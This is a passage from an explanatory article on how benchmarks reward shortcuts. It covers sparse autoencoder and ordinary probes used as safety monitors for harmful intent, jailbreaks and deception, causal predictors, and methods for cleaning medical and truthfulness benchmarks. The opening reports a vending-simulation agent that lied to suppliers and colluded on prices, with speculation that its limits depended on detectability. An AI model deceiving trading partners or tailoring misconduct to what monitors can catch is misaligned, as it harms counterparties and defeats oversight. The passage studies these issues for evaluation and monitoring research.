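Alternatively, reviewers could subtract a fixed amount for each violation after the run. As with deducting points for wrong answers, someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be. Deducting only the refunds an agent owed would barely change the ranking because the amounts are so small. Scoring every dishonest run as zero would change it completely, but the scores would no longer distinguish skilled liars from incompetent ones. Publishing the balance next to a count of violations avoids both problems, although readers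 would have to weigh the two themselves.

The agent's prompt should also state the rules. TechRepublic recommends adding explicit limits to an instruction such as "maximize profit", including bans on making false claims to suppliers and coordinating prices. The balance would then measure how well an agent earns money within those limits, provided that reviewers caught any violations.

That condition is demanding, especially if developers train models on the resulting score. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. A penalty that depends on detection could strengthen that tendency, because a lie that nobody notices would still raise the balance without a penalty.

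## Sparse autoencoder probes and causal predictors: losses that shortcuts do not explain

In most of the cases so far, the constrained model lost at least partly because the test rewarded something the model did not use. Researchers expected two other constrained methods to win once shortcuts stopped working. Sparse autoencoder probes read a language model's internal state through features that a person can name, and causal predictors use only the causes of the outcome they predict. Both usually lost, even on new kinds of data.

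### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether the user wants help with a crime. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the language model has already produced the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent.

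An ordinary probe is a logistic regression with a weight for each of several thousand activations. The weights are hard to interpret, because a single activation usually responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that tries to separate those concepts. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a list *z*, usually a much longer one, and its decoder uses *z* to produce a reconstruction *x̂* of the original activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a common training objective:

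minimize ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry is called a feature, and because few features are active at once, a feature often matches a single concept, such as the Byzantine Empire. An SAE learns its features during training, and researchers then name each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. The developers of a concept bottleneck model instead choose the concepts before training.

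An SAE probe bases its prediction on a small number of these features, so it is the constrained model here. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expected it to do well on new data. They reasoned that if harmful prompts in the training data happened to share a formatting quirk, an ordinary probe could pick up traces of it through its thousands of weights, while a probe limited to a few features, such as ones for danger and violence, would probably be less able to.

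### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods, including decision trees and a small neural network.

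To simulate choosing a method for real use, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data for each task, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when it was an option, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

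That was no great surprise, since a readable set of features should matter more when the data are poor. The harder conditions did not help SAE probes either:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from having them |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from having them |
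| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Translated or altered texts in eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer represented the test data well, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

If the SAE probes failed under distribution shift because they used spurious features, removing those features should have fixed them. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance on three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

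The relevant features were themselves unreliable. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The description was accurate for the training data but did not indicate that the feature was specific to English.

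An earlier experiment on a single dataset found a slight advantage for SAE probes when it combined each feature's activations across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat a baseline that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to use all the tokens too, and the share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, apparent gains from SAEs repeatedly shrank like this during the project, although the researchers wanted SAEs to win. Weak baselines can therefore bias a comparison in favor of a constrained model, just as shortcuts can bias it against one.

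### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported negative results on detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful, a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model drop its safeguards. Other examples paired a harmful text with an instruction that made the prompt innocuous, such as asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test had 3,850 examples from other collections, with new innocuous instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals, and two jailbreaks absent from training.

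The ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and did almost perfectly on familiar test data, but were distinctly worse on the shifted data. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

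Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC was 0.002 lower than normal on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the shifted data. A test without a distribution shift would have missed nearly all of this loss. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the reconstruction kept only 26% of the margin by which a published probe separated its two classes.

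Known shortcuts can't explain the ordinary probe's lead over the SAE probe, because the researchers removed them before the comparison. While examining the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so they evened out this and other formatting differences.

The SAE helped the team find the shortcut, and the ordinary probe then benefited from the cleaner data. Without that cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the formatting cues and done worse on the shifted test. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an ordinary probe can reveal such cues too. In a collection of human and AI writing, an SAE feature led them to notice that AI texts were more likely to end in a period and human texts in a space. They could have found this with the ordinary probe, which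 responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on a large body of other text.

Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing these results and similar ones from other groups. On this task, however, an SAE probe could hardly outperform the ordinary probe, which was already nearly perfect. A fairer test of the original idea would use a distribution shift on which ordinary probes fail.

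### What supporters of SAEs answer

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes that these experiments test how well SAEs represent concepts. He thinks even a perfect SAE, with a readable feature for everything in the activations, might not give probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. Smith and colleagues came to share some of this doubt. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case no small set of features can express it. Spurious patterns may also have clear features, so a probe limited to 20 features could still rely on them.

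Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks in which people already know the concept they want to detect. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody has specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline. They also point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so an ordinary probe has an advantage in detecting a known concept. This is a good defense of SAEs as research tools, and the question-mark feature is an example of a concept found this way, but they mostly concede that ordinary probes are better at detecting known concepts.

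Some groups have reported better results for SAE probes. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that SAE-based methods beat probes on raw activations when little computing power was available at inference. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for detecting personal information, trained on synthetic data, worked much better on real data than other probes did. Researchers had originally hoped for this advantage, but Goodfire helped develop the system and has an interest in its success.

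Other evidence is mixed. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied how well a model recognizes questions it can answer. SAE features transferred inconsistently between datasets, but ordinary probes also varied widely in performance on new data.

### Work from 2026

The SAEs themselves may be at fault. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variation in the activations.

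On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These versions scored 0.69 on a standard test of probing with a few features, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs, and 0.87 on a test of interpretability, compared with 0.90. Like shortcut-only baselines, they show how much of the score an SAE can get without learning most of what it is supposed to learn, which is a problem with the usual SAE metrics themselves.

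Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trace the failure to the SAE's dictionary, the set of activation directions that its features stand for. In their artificial data, the target concept always appeared with certain others during training and with different ones in the shifted test, so a probe could learn to rely on the wrong concept. A slower method, which solves for the active features separately for each input, was about 97% accurate on the new combinations when given the true dictionary. When it had to learn the dictionary from data with up to 500 concepts, it still beat an ordinary probe, 92% to 83%. With many more concepts, it failed to learn a good dictionary and was less accurate than the probe.

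On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the slower method averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for ordinary probes and 94.6% for SAE probes. These tests involved no distribution shift, but they suggest that most of the SAE probes' loss comes from current SAEs, since the slower method also uses sparse features and avoids the loss.

Detecting lies is a harder test than detecting harmful intent. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested ordinary probes on models that denied knowing how to do something dangerous. One probe, trained on other kinds of lies, had an AUC of 0.13, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained on this kind of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.95. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features performed about as well as raw activations,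 so they gave no general advantage even though ordinary probes transfer badly between kinds of lies.

A different way of choosing readable features worked better. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds. Instead of SAE features, they used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model described the texts at each end of 100 components and rated how well each contrast would carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 highest-rated components.

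| Probe trained on role-played deception | Hiding insider trading in a report | Deliberately underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labeled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The figures are AUCs. Choosing features by description closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on one test and 25% on the other. The ordinary probe had evidently picked up cues specific to role-playing, and reading the descriptions helped remove some of them. The experiment used one small model and one training set, but it supports the original idea that interpretability can help a probe avoid shortcuts. A standard SAE probe instead chooses the features that best separate the training examples, which may include spurious ones.

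### Why causal features should carry over

A more direct way to avoid spurious cues is to let a model use only features that cause the outcome. In a table of data, a feature is a column, such as age or education. If education affects diabetes risk the same way everywhere, a model of that effect should still work when the mix of people changes. A correlation that doesn't come from such a stable effect may disappear, as the asthma rule would if hospitals changed how they treat asthmatics.

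Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theory before testing it. A domain is a population or setting, such as one group of patients. Suppose that the table contains every direct cause of the outcome, and that a new domain may change the features in any way but leaves the causal mechanism alone. Then

error of the causal model in the new domain ≤ min over all models *f* of [ max over all possible domains of the error of *f* ]

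Under the theory, no model has a smaller worst-case error than the causal one, but another model may have a smaller error in a typical domain, or in one that differs only a little from the training data.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt used 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task was divided into domains, such as racial groups for the diabetes task. To sort the features, Nastl and Hardt consulted published studies and a medical practitioner.

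They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. For diabetes, these features included education, sex, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that might be causes, effects or both, such as obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. Anti-causal features, such as high blood pressure, are consequences of the outcome.

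| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Lead exposure in children | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, using many learning methods for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, ahead of those with the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than always give the most common answer.

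The models with all the features were also more stable in seven tasks, losing significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain. The causal model lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where it always gave the most common answer.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. Effects can be good evidence of their causes, as symptoms are often the best evidence of a disease. Training methods meant to find stable causal relationships did not beat standard methods trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the researchers could use them.

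### Mild shifts and wrongly sorted features

The main objection is that the non-causal correlations still held in these domains. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps and found that many non-causal features had almost the same relationship to the outcome in both domains. A model that ignored those features therefore lost accuracy without any benefit.

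Their simulation shows when the order changes. The outcome is

*y* = *ax* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise

Here *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a list of non-causal ones, and *s* sets the strength of their relationship to the outcome. In training, *s* is 1. Machlanski and colleagues found that the model with all the features performed better when *s* stayed at 1, but the causal model performed better when *s* changed to −1.

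The values in between are easy to work out if *x* and **r** are independent, the noise has variance 1, and there is plenty of training data. The full model learns *ax* + **b** · **r**, and the causal model learns *ax*. If *V* is the variance of **b** · **r**, their average squared errors in a new domain are

full model: 1 + (1 − *s*)²*V*

causal model: 1 + *s*²*V*

The causal model has the smaller error only when *s* is below one half, so the non-causal relationship must lose more than half its strength before ignoring it pays. With *V* = 1:

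| Strength *s* in the new domain | Error of the full model | Error of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

For values of *s* between −1 and 1, the full model's worst error is 5 and the causal model's is 2. The causal model limits the worst error, as the theory predicts, but its error is larger than the full model's whenever the shift is mild. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion in their own simulations. They question whether the theory's assumptions hold in ordinary tabular data, but they don't dispute the theory itself. They argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which those methods do better.

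Machlanski and colleagues also question how Nastl and Hardt sorted the features. Some features labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relationships to the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that these features were sorted wrongly or that unrecorded causes interfered. A real effect can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

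Nastl and Hardt expected to have sorted some features wrongly, so they removed causal features one at a time and added others to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat using all the features. The lead-exposure task has 7 features and only 127 possible sets, so 500 tries could cover nearly all of them. The diabetes task has 25 features and more than 33 million possible sets, so the search could easily have missed the right one. None of these checks can account for causes missing from the table.

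The one exception was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain rose when the researchers removed the skill that the question tested. Because that skill is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, the exception does not support causal models.

### What a persistent loss can establish

The two cases differ in how well they separate a real cost of the constraint from a poorly developed method.

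Nastl and Hardt gave the same learning methods either all the features or only some of them, so the restriction itself caused the loss of accuracy. That loss matters to anyone working in domains like theirs. The stable non-causal features kept working where people would use the model, so they were not shortcuts there. The result does not show what would happen if those features stopped predicting the outcome.

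Some of the shifts in the SAE results did break cues, and the harmful-intent test had already excluded the known cues, so shortcuts are a poor explanation for the ordinary probe's lead. But an SAE probe is restricted to a few readable features and also relies on a particular tool to find them. The results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, and of Yoo and Skapars, suggest that better tools could recover at least some of the loss, so it would be premature to attribute all of it to the requirement that probes be interpretable.

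Both conclusions hold only for the kinds of shift that researchers have tried. Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may prove useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside the hospital. The asthma rule could reverse there. In the simulation, that would correspond to *s* moving from 1 to below zero, where the causal model performs better.

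## How to detect shortcut rewards and build metrics that exclude them

The shortcut sits in a different place in almost every one of the seven cases, so no single test would have exposed them all.

| Case | Where the shortcut sits | Test that exposes it | Did closing it reverse the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk models | Recorded outcomes, which reflect the extra care asthmatics received | Doctors reading the model's curves | Probably, but no ethical study could measure it |
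| Robust image classifiers | Input features that people do not notice | Attacks that reverse those features | Yes on attacked pictures, though the attack also makes the cue misleading |
| Concept bottleneck models | A hidden channel in the decimals of the concept estimates | Replacing the estimates with the true concepts | Yes with a complete set of concepts |
| Language models that decline to answer | The scoring rule | Regrading with a penalty for errors | Yes on SimpleQA, but not at the top of the latest AA-Omniscience ranking |
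| Coding and cybersecurity agents | The test environment | Rerunning the tasks without the web or stored solutions | Only below first place |
| Vending agents | The objective, which counts only money | Rerunning the simulation so that lies earn nothing | Nobody has tried |
| Sparse autoencoder probes and causal predictors | Input features, as far as researchers suspected | Testing on new kinds of data | No, the constrained models usually still lost |

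The effort needed to check for a shortcut depends largely on where the shortcut is. Regrading old answers takes little effort, but rerunning agents takes much more. If the shortcut is in the recorded outcomes, further tests on the same records can't expose it.

The last row shows why, before blaming the metric, a researcher needs evidence that the cue earns points and that the winning model uses it. Two studies of medical image benchmarks show how to test each claim.

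### A text-only model that came first on an X-ray test

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the images. The researchers tested eight multimodal models, which accept both text and images. Google's MedGemma did best, answering 83.24% of the questions correctly. On a sample of 200 cases, it scored 83.84%, while the best of three radiology residents scored 77.27%. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI exceeded human experts.

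In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues built a shortcut-only baseline for this benchmark. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably not seen the questions before this training. On the held-out test it ranked first, ahead of much larger multimodal models, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of its explanations of what the X-rays showed were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so reading a model's explanations would not have exposed the problem.

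The result proves that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray, but not that MedGemma ignored the X-rays. In the formula *S* = *s* + (1 − *s*)·*a*·*u*, the baseline shows that *a*, the share of tasks on which the metric accepts the shortcut, is large. It gives little information about *u*, how often a particular model takes the shortcut. The baseline was also trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style, and many of the other models may not have been.

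To learn more about the rivals, Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six other benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that they were missing. The models often described the missing images in detail, which the study calls a mirage. The mirage score is

accuracy without images / accuracy with images

It averaged 70% to 80% for the four models, and ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks.

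These figures overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 questions right without images (48%) and 76% right with them, so its mirage score is 48/76, or 63%. Random guessing would get 25%, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the score to (48 − 25)/(76 − 25), or 45%. Chance matters even more on VQA-RAD, where all 430 questions are yes-or-no. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

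The wording of the prompt also affects the result of a test without images. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and rose in only 5. Benchmark designers often use this kind of instruction to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some.

### Cleaning the benchmark with the models it compares

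Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for cleaning benchmarks. Each model first answers every question without the image. The researchers then delete every question that any model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and remove any others it can answer, but they skipped this step in their own tests.

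| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

After the cleaning, Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place on all three benchmarks, while second and third place swapped on two. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from leading Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points to trailing it by 1.1. That gap is about five questions, which is too small to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is better.

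B-Clean also deletes many questions that contain no clue. If three models guessed independently at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on about 58% of them (1 − 0.75³). B-Clean deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so chance accounts for fewer than 58 of those 75 percentage points, but probably still many of them.

The method distorts the remaining scores as well. MicroVQA labels its options A to E, so random guessing should get about 20%, yet GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% on the cleaned version. This is probably because the cleaning kept only questions on which the models' guesses from the text alone are wrong. A model that still makes those guesses when it has the image will score below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models not used in the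 cleaning.

*Seeing is Believing* (2026) uses a gentler filter that separates lucky guesses from the other right answers a model gives without an image. It counts an answer as lucky if the model gave every option a probability below 65%. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) also uses a gentler filter, which deletes a question only if a group of models averages at least two thirds on it without the image. This filter and another for questions that every model gets right together removed 30% of the 386,324 questions in 43 benchmarks.

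### Swapping and covering the X-ray

Removing the image shows how a model answers without it, but the model may work differently when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026, later revised), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When asked whether a finding was present, three multimodal models that normally used the X-ray said "No" whenever they answered, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "No".

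The audit's main test therefore keeps the question but replaces the X-ray with another patient's. Suppose the question is whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, and the correct answer for the original X-ray is yes. A model that reads X-rays should still answer yes if the new patient has pneumonia and answer no otherwise. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems, including two that received no image and one simple classifier that received no text. The last two columns of the table cover only answers that were right with the original X-ray.

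| System | Accuracy on all questions | Answers changed, same finding | Answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2% (on fewer questions) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
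| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

The first four systems passed, because their answers changed much more often when the new X-ray showed the opposite finding. But they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong, so they used the image only part of the time. LLaVA-Med received the image but answered "Yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both swaps, so they did not follow the finding. The two text-only systems could not have passed. The results were the same on a second collection of X-rays.

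Ordinary accuracy gives a misleading ranking here. The text-only MedGemma beat two multimodal models overall. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma. But it tended to answer "Yes", and always answering "Yes" to those questions would have scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues corrected for this with balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on "Yes" cases and its accuracy on "No" cases, so a constant answer scores 50%. On questions whose answer depends on the X-ray, Gemma led the text-only MedGemma by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy. This reversal resembles those in the seven cases, and it came from choosing better questions and a better metric.

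Balancing present and absent findings also changes the comparison with doctors. On 80 cases where the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "Yes" every time, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. On 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, two of the radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

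Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist marked as evidence for the finding. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, while an equally large black box elsewhere in the lungs or chest changed about 10%. For Qwen, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, so it made little difference whether the box covered the marked region. This test is less reliable than the swap. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120 marked regions, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. The radiologists in the study also varied in how they responded to the covered region. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers, and another changed only 13.3%.

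A model that passes the swap may still rely on a visual shortcut, such as the chest tube in an X-ray of a collapsed lung, because a swap that removes the condition usually removes the tube too. To rule this out, researchers would need pairs of X-rays that differ only in whether the condition is present.

### Truthfulness benchmarks that reward style

Some benchmarks have answers that contain cues to which one is correct. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and developers widely use it to measure honesty. Its current version gives each question one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues tested whether a program could pick the true answer from style alone.

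Their shortcut-only baseline was a logistic regression that never saw the question. It used six features of each answer:

- how many negations it contains, such as "not"
- whether it starts with one
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

The researchers trained it on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until they had tested on every pair. On TruthfulQA it was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance.

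| Benchmark | AUC from the six features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 0.509 |

HaluEval QA tests whether models can tell accurate answers from hallucinated ones. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a program can do very well by choosing the shorter answer. HaluBench, a later benchmark, includes 10,000 examples copied from HaluEval QA, so it has the same flaw.

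The main cue in TruthfulQA is negation. Without the negation count, the baseline's AUC falls to 0.641. The true answer to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen, so a model could gain points by favoring answers that contain "not". A more careful model that judged each claim on its content would gain nothing from this pattern.

To see whether models pick up this habit, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the style of a true one. They used TruthfulQA to train simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right on only 26.7% of the new pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA, it reached 45.0%. The cleaning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on these pairs, but made no significant difference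 to any of the nine on 131 naturally written pairs.

The cleaning method gives each pair *i* a score

*bᵢ* = Σ |*β*| · |*Δᵢ*|, summed over the features on which the pair follows the general pattern

Here *Δᵢ* is the difference between the true and the false answer on one feature, in standardized units, and *β* is the weight the baseline gives that feature. A pair whose true answer has three more negations than the false one gets a high score, while a pair that goes against the pattern scores zero. The program repeatedly deletes the pair with the highest score and refits the baseline until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pair that doesn't push the AUC above 0.53. This leaves 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528.

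### Removing questions

Many benchmarks have no separate training set on which to train a baseline. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored. Every question then gets a score from a model that did not train on it.

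Comparing the model before and after this training separates two kinds of shortcut. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of rooms in videos, training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model had learned accidental patterns in the benchmark, such as "2" being the answer to more than half of the counting questions. On MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, training made almost no difference (34.2 before and 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o gets 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without images, apparently because it already has the knowledge needed to answer them.

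Brown and colleagues then removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions with hand-written filters, for example those whose answer was close to the typical size of the object. They tested the result on a video model that they had trained on similar questions:

| Version of VSI-Bench | Score with video | Score without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Cleaned | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
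| Same number of questions removed at random | | | 12.4 |

The last row is a control, because deleting half of a benchmark can change the scores for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Random removal left the gap unchanged, so the filter's effect came from which questions it removed. On MMMU, where training had revealed few patterns, a similar filter did no better than random removal.

### Adjusting the score for a cue

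Removing questions doesn't work for a cue that every answer has to some degree, such as length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model and a baseline model each answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges which answer is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge tends to prefer longer answers, so a model that has to be brief loses points. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

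They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice. With a fixed baseline, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to an instruction is

*P* = logistic(*θ* + *φ*·tanh(*d*/*σ*) + *ψγ*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The parts inside the brackets are

- *θ*, how good the model is compared with the baseline
- *φ*·tanh(*d*/*σ*), the effect of length, where *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is how strongly length affects this model's results
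- *ψγ*, the effect of the instruction, where *γ* is its difficulty for the baseline and *ψ* is how much that difficulty matters for this model

The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the other, further length adds little. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic(*θ* + *ψγ*) over all instructions

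This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long. Suppose *θ* is −0.5, the length term is +0.9 and the instruction term is zero. The model then wins about 60% of comparisons (logistic(0.4)), but only about 38% without the length term (logistic(−0.5)).

After the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether it was asked for brief or detailed answers. The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

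Adjusting for length reversed the order of some models. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, had a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for an older GPT-4 version whose answers averaged 1,140 characters. After the adjustment, the rates were 30.0% and 30.2%, so length accounted for all of the Mistral model's 19-point lead.

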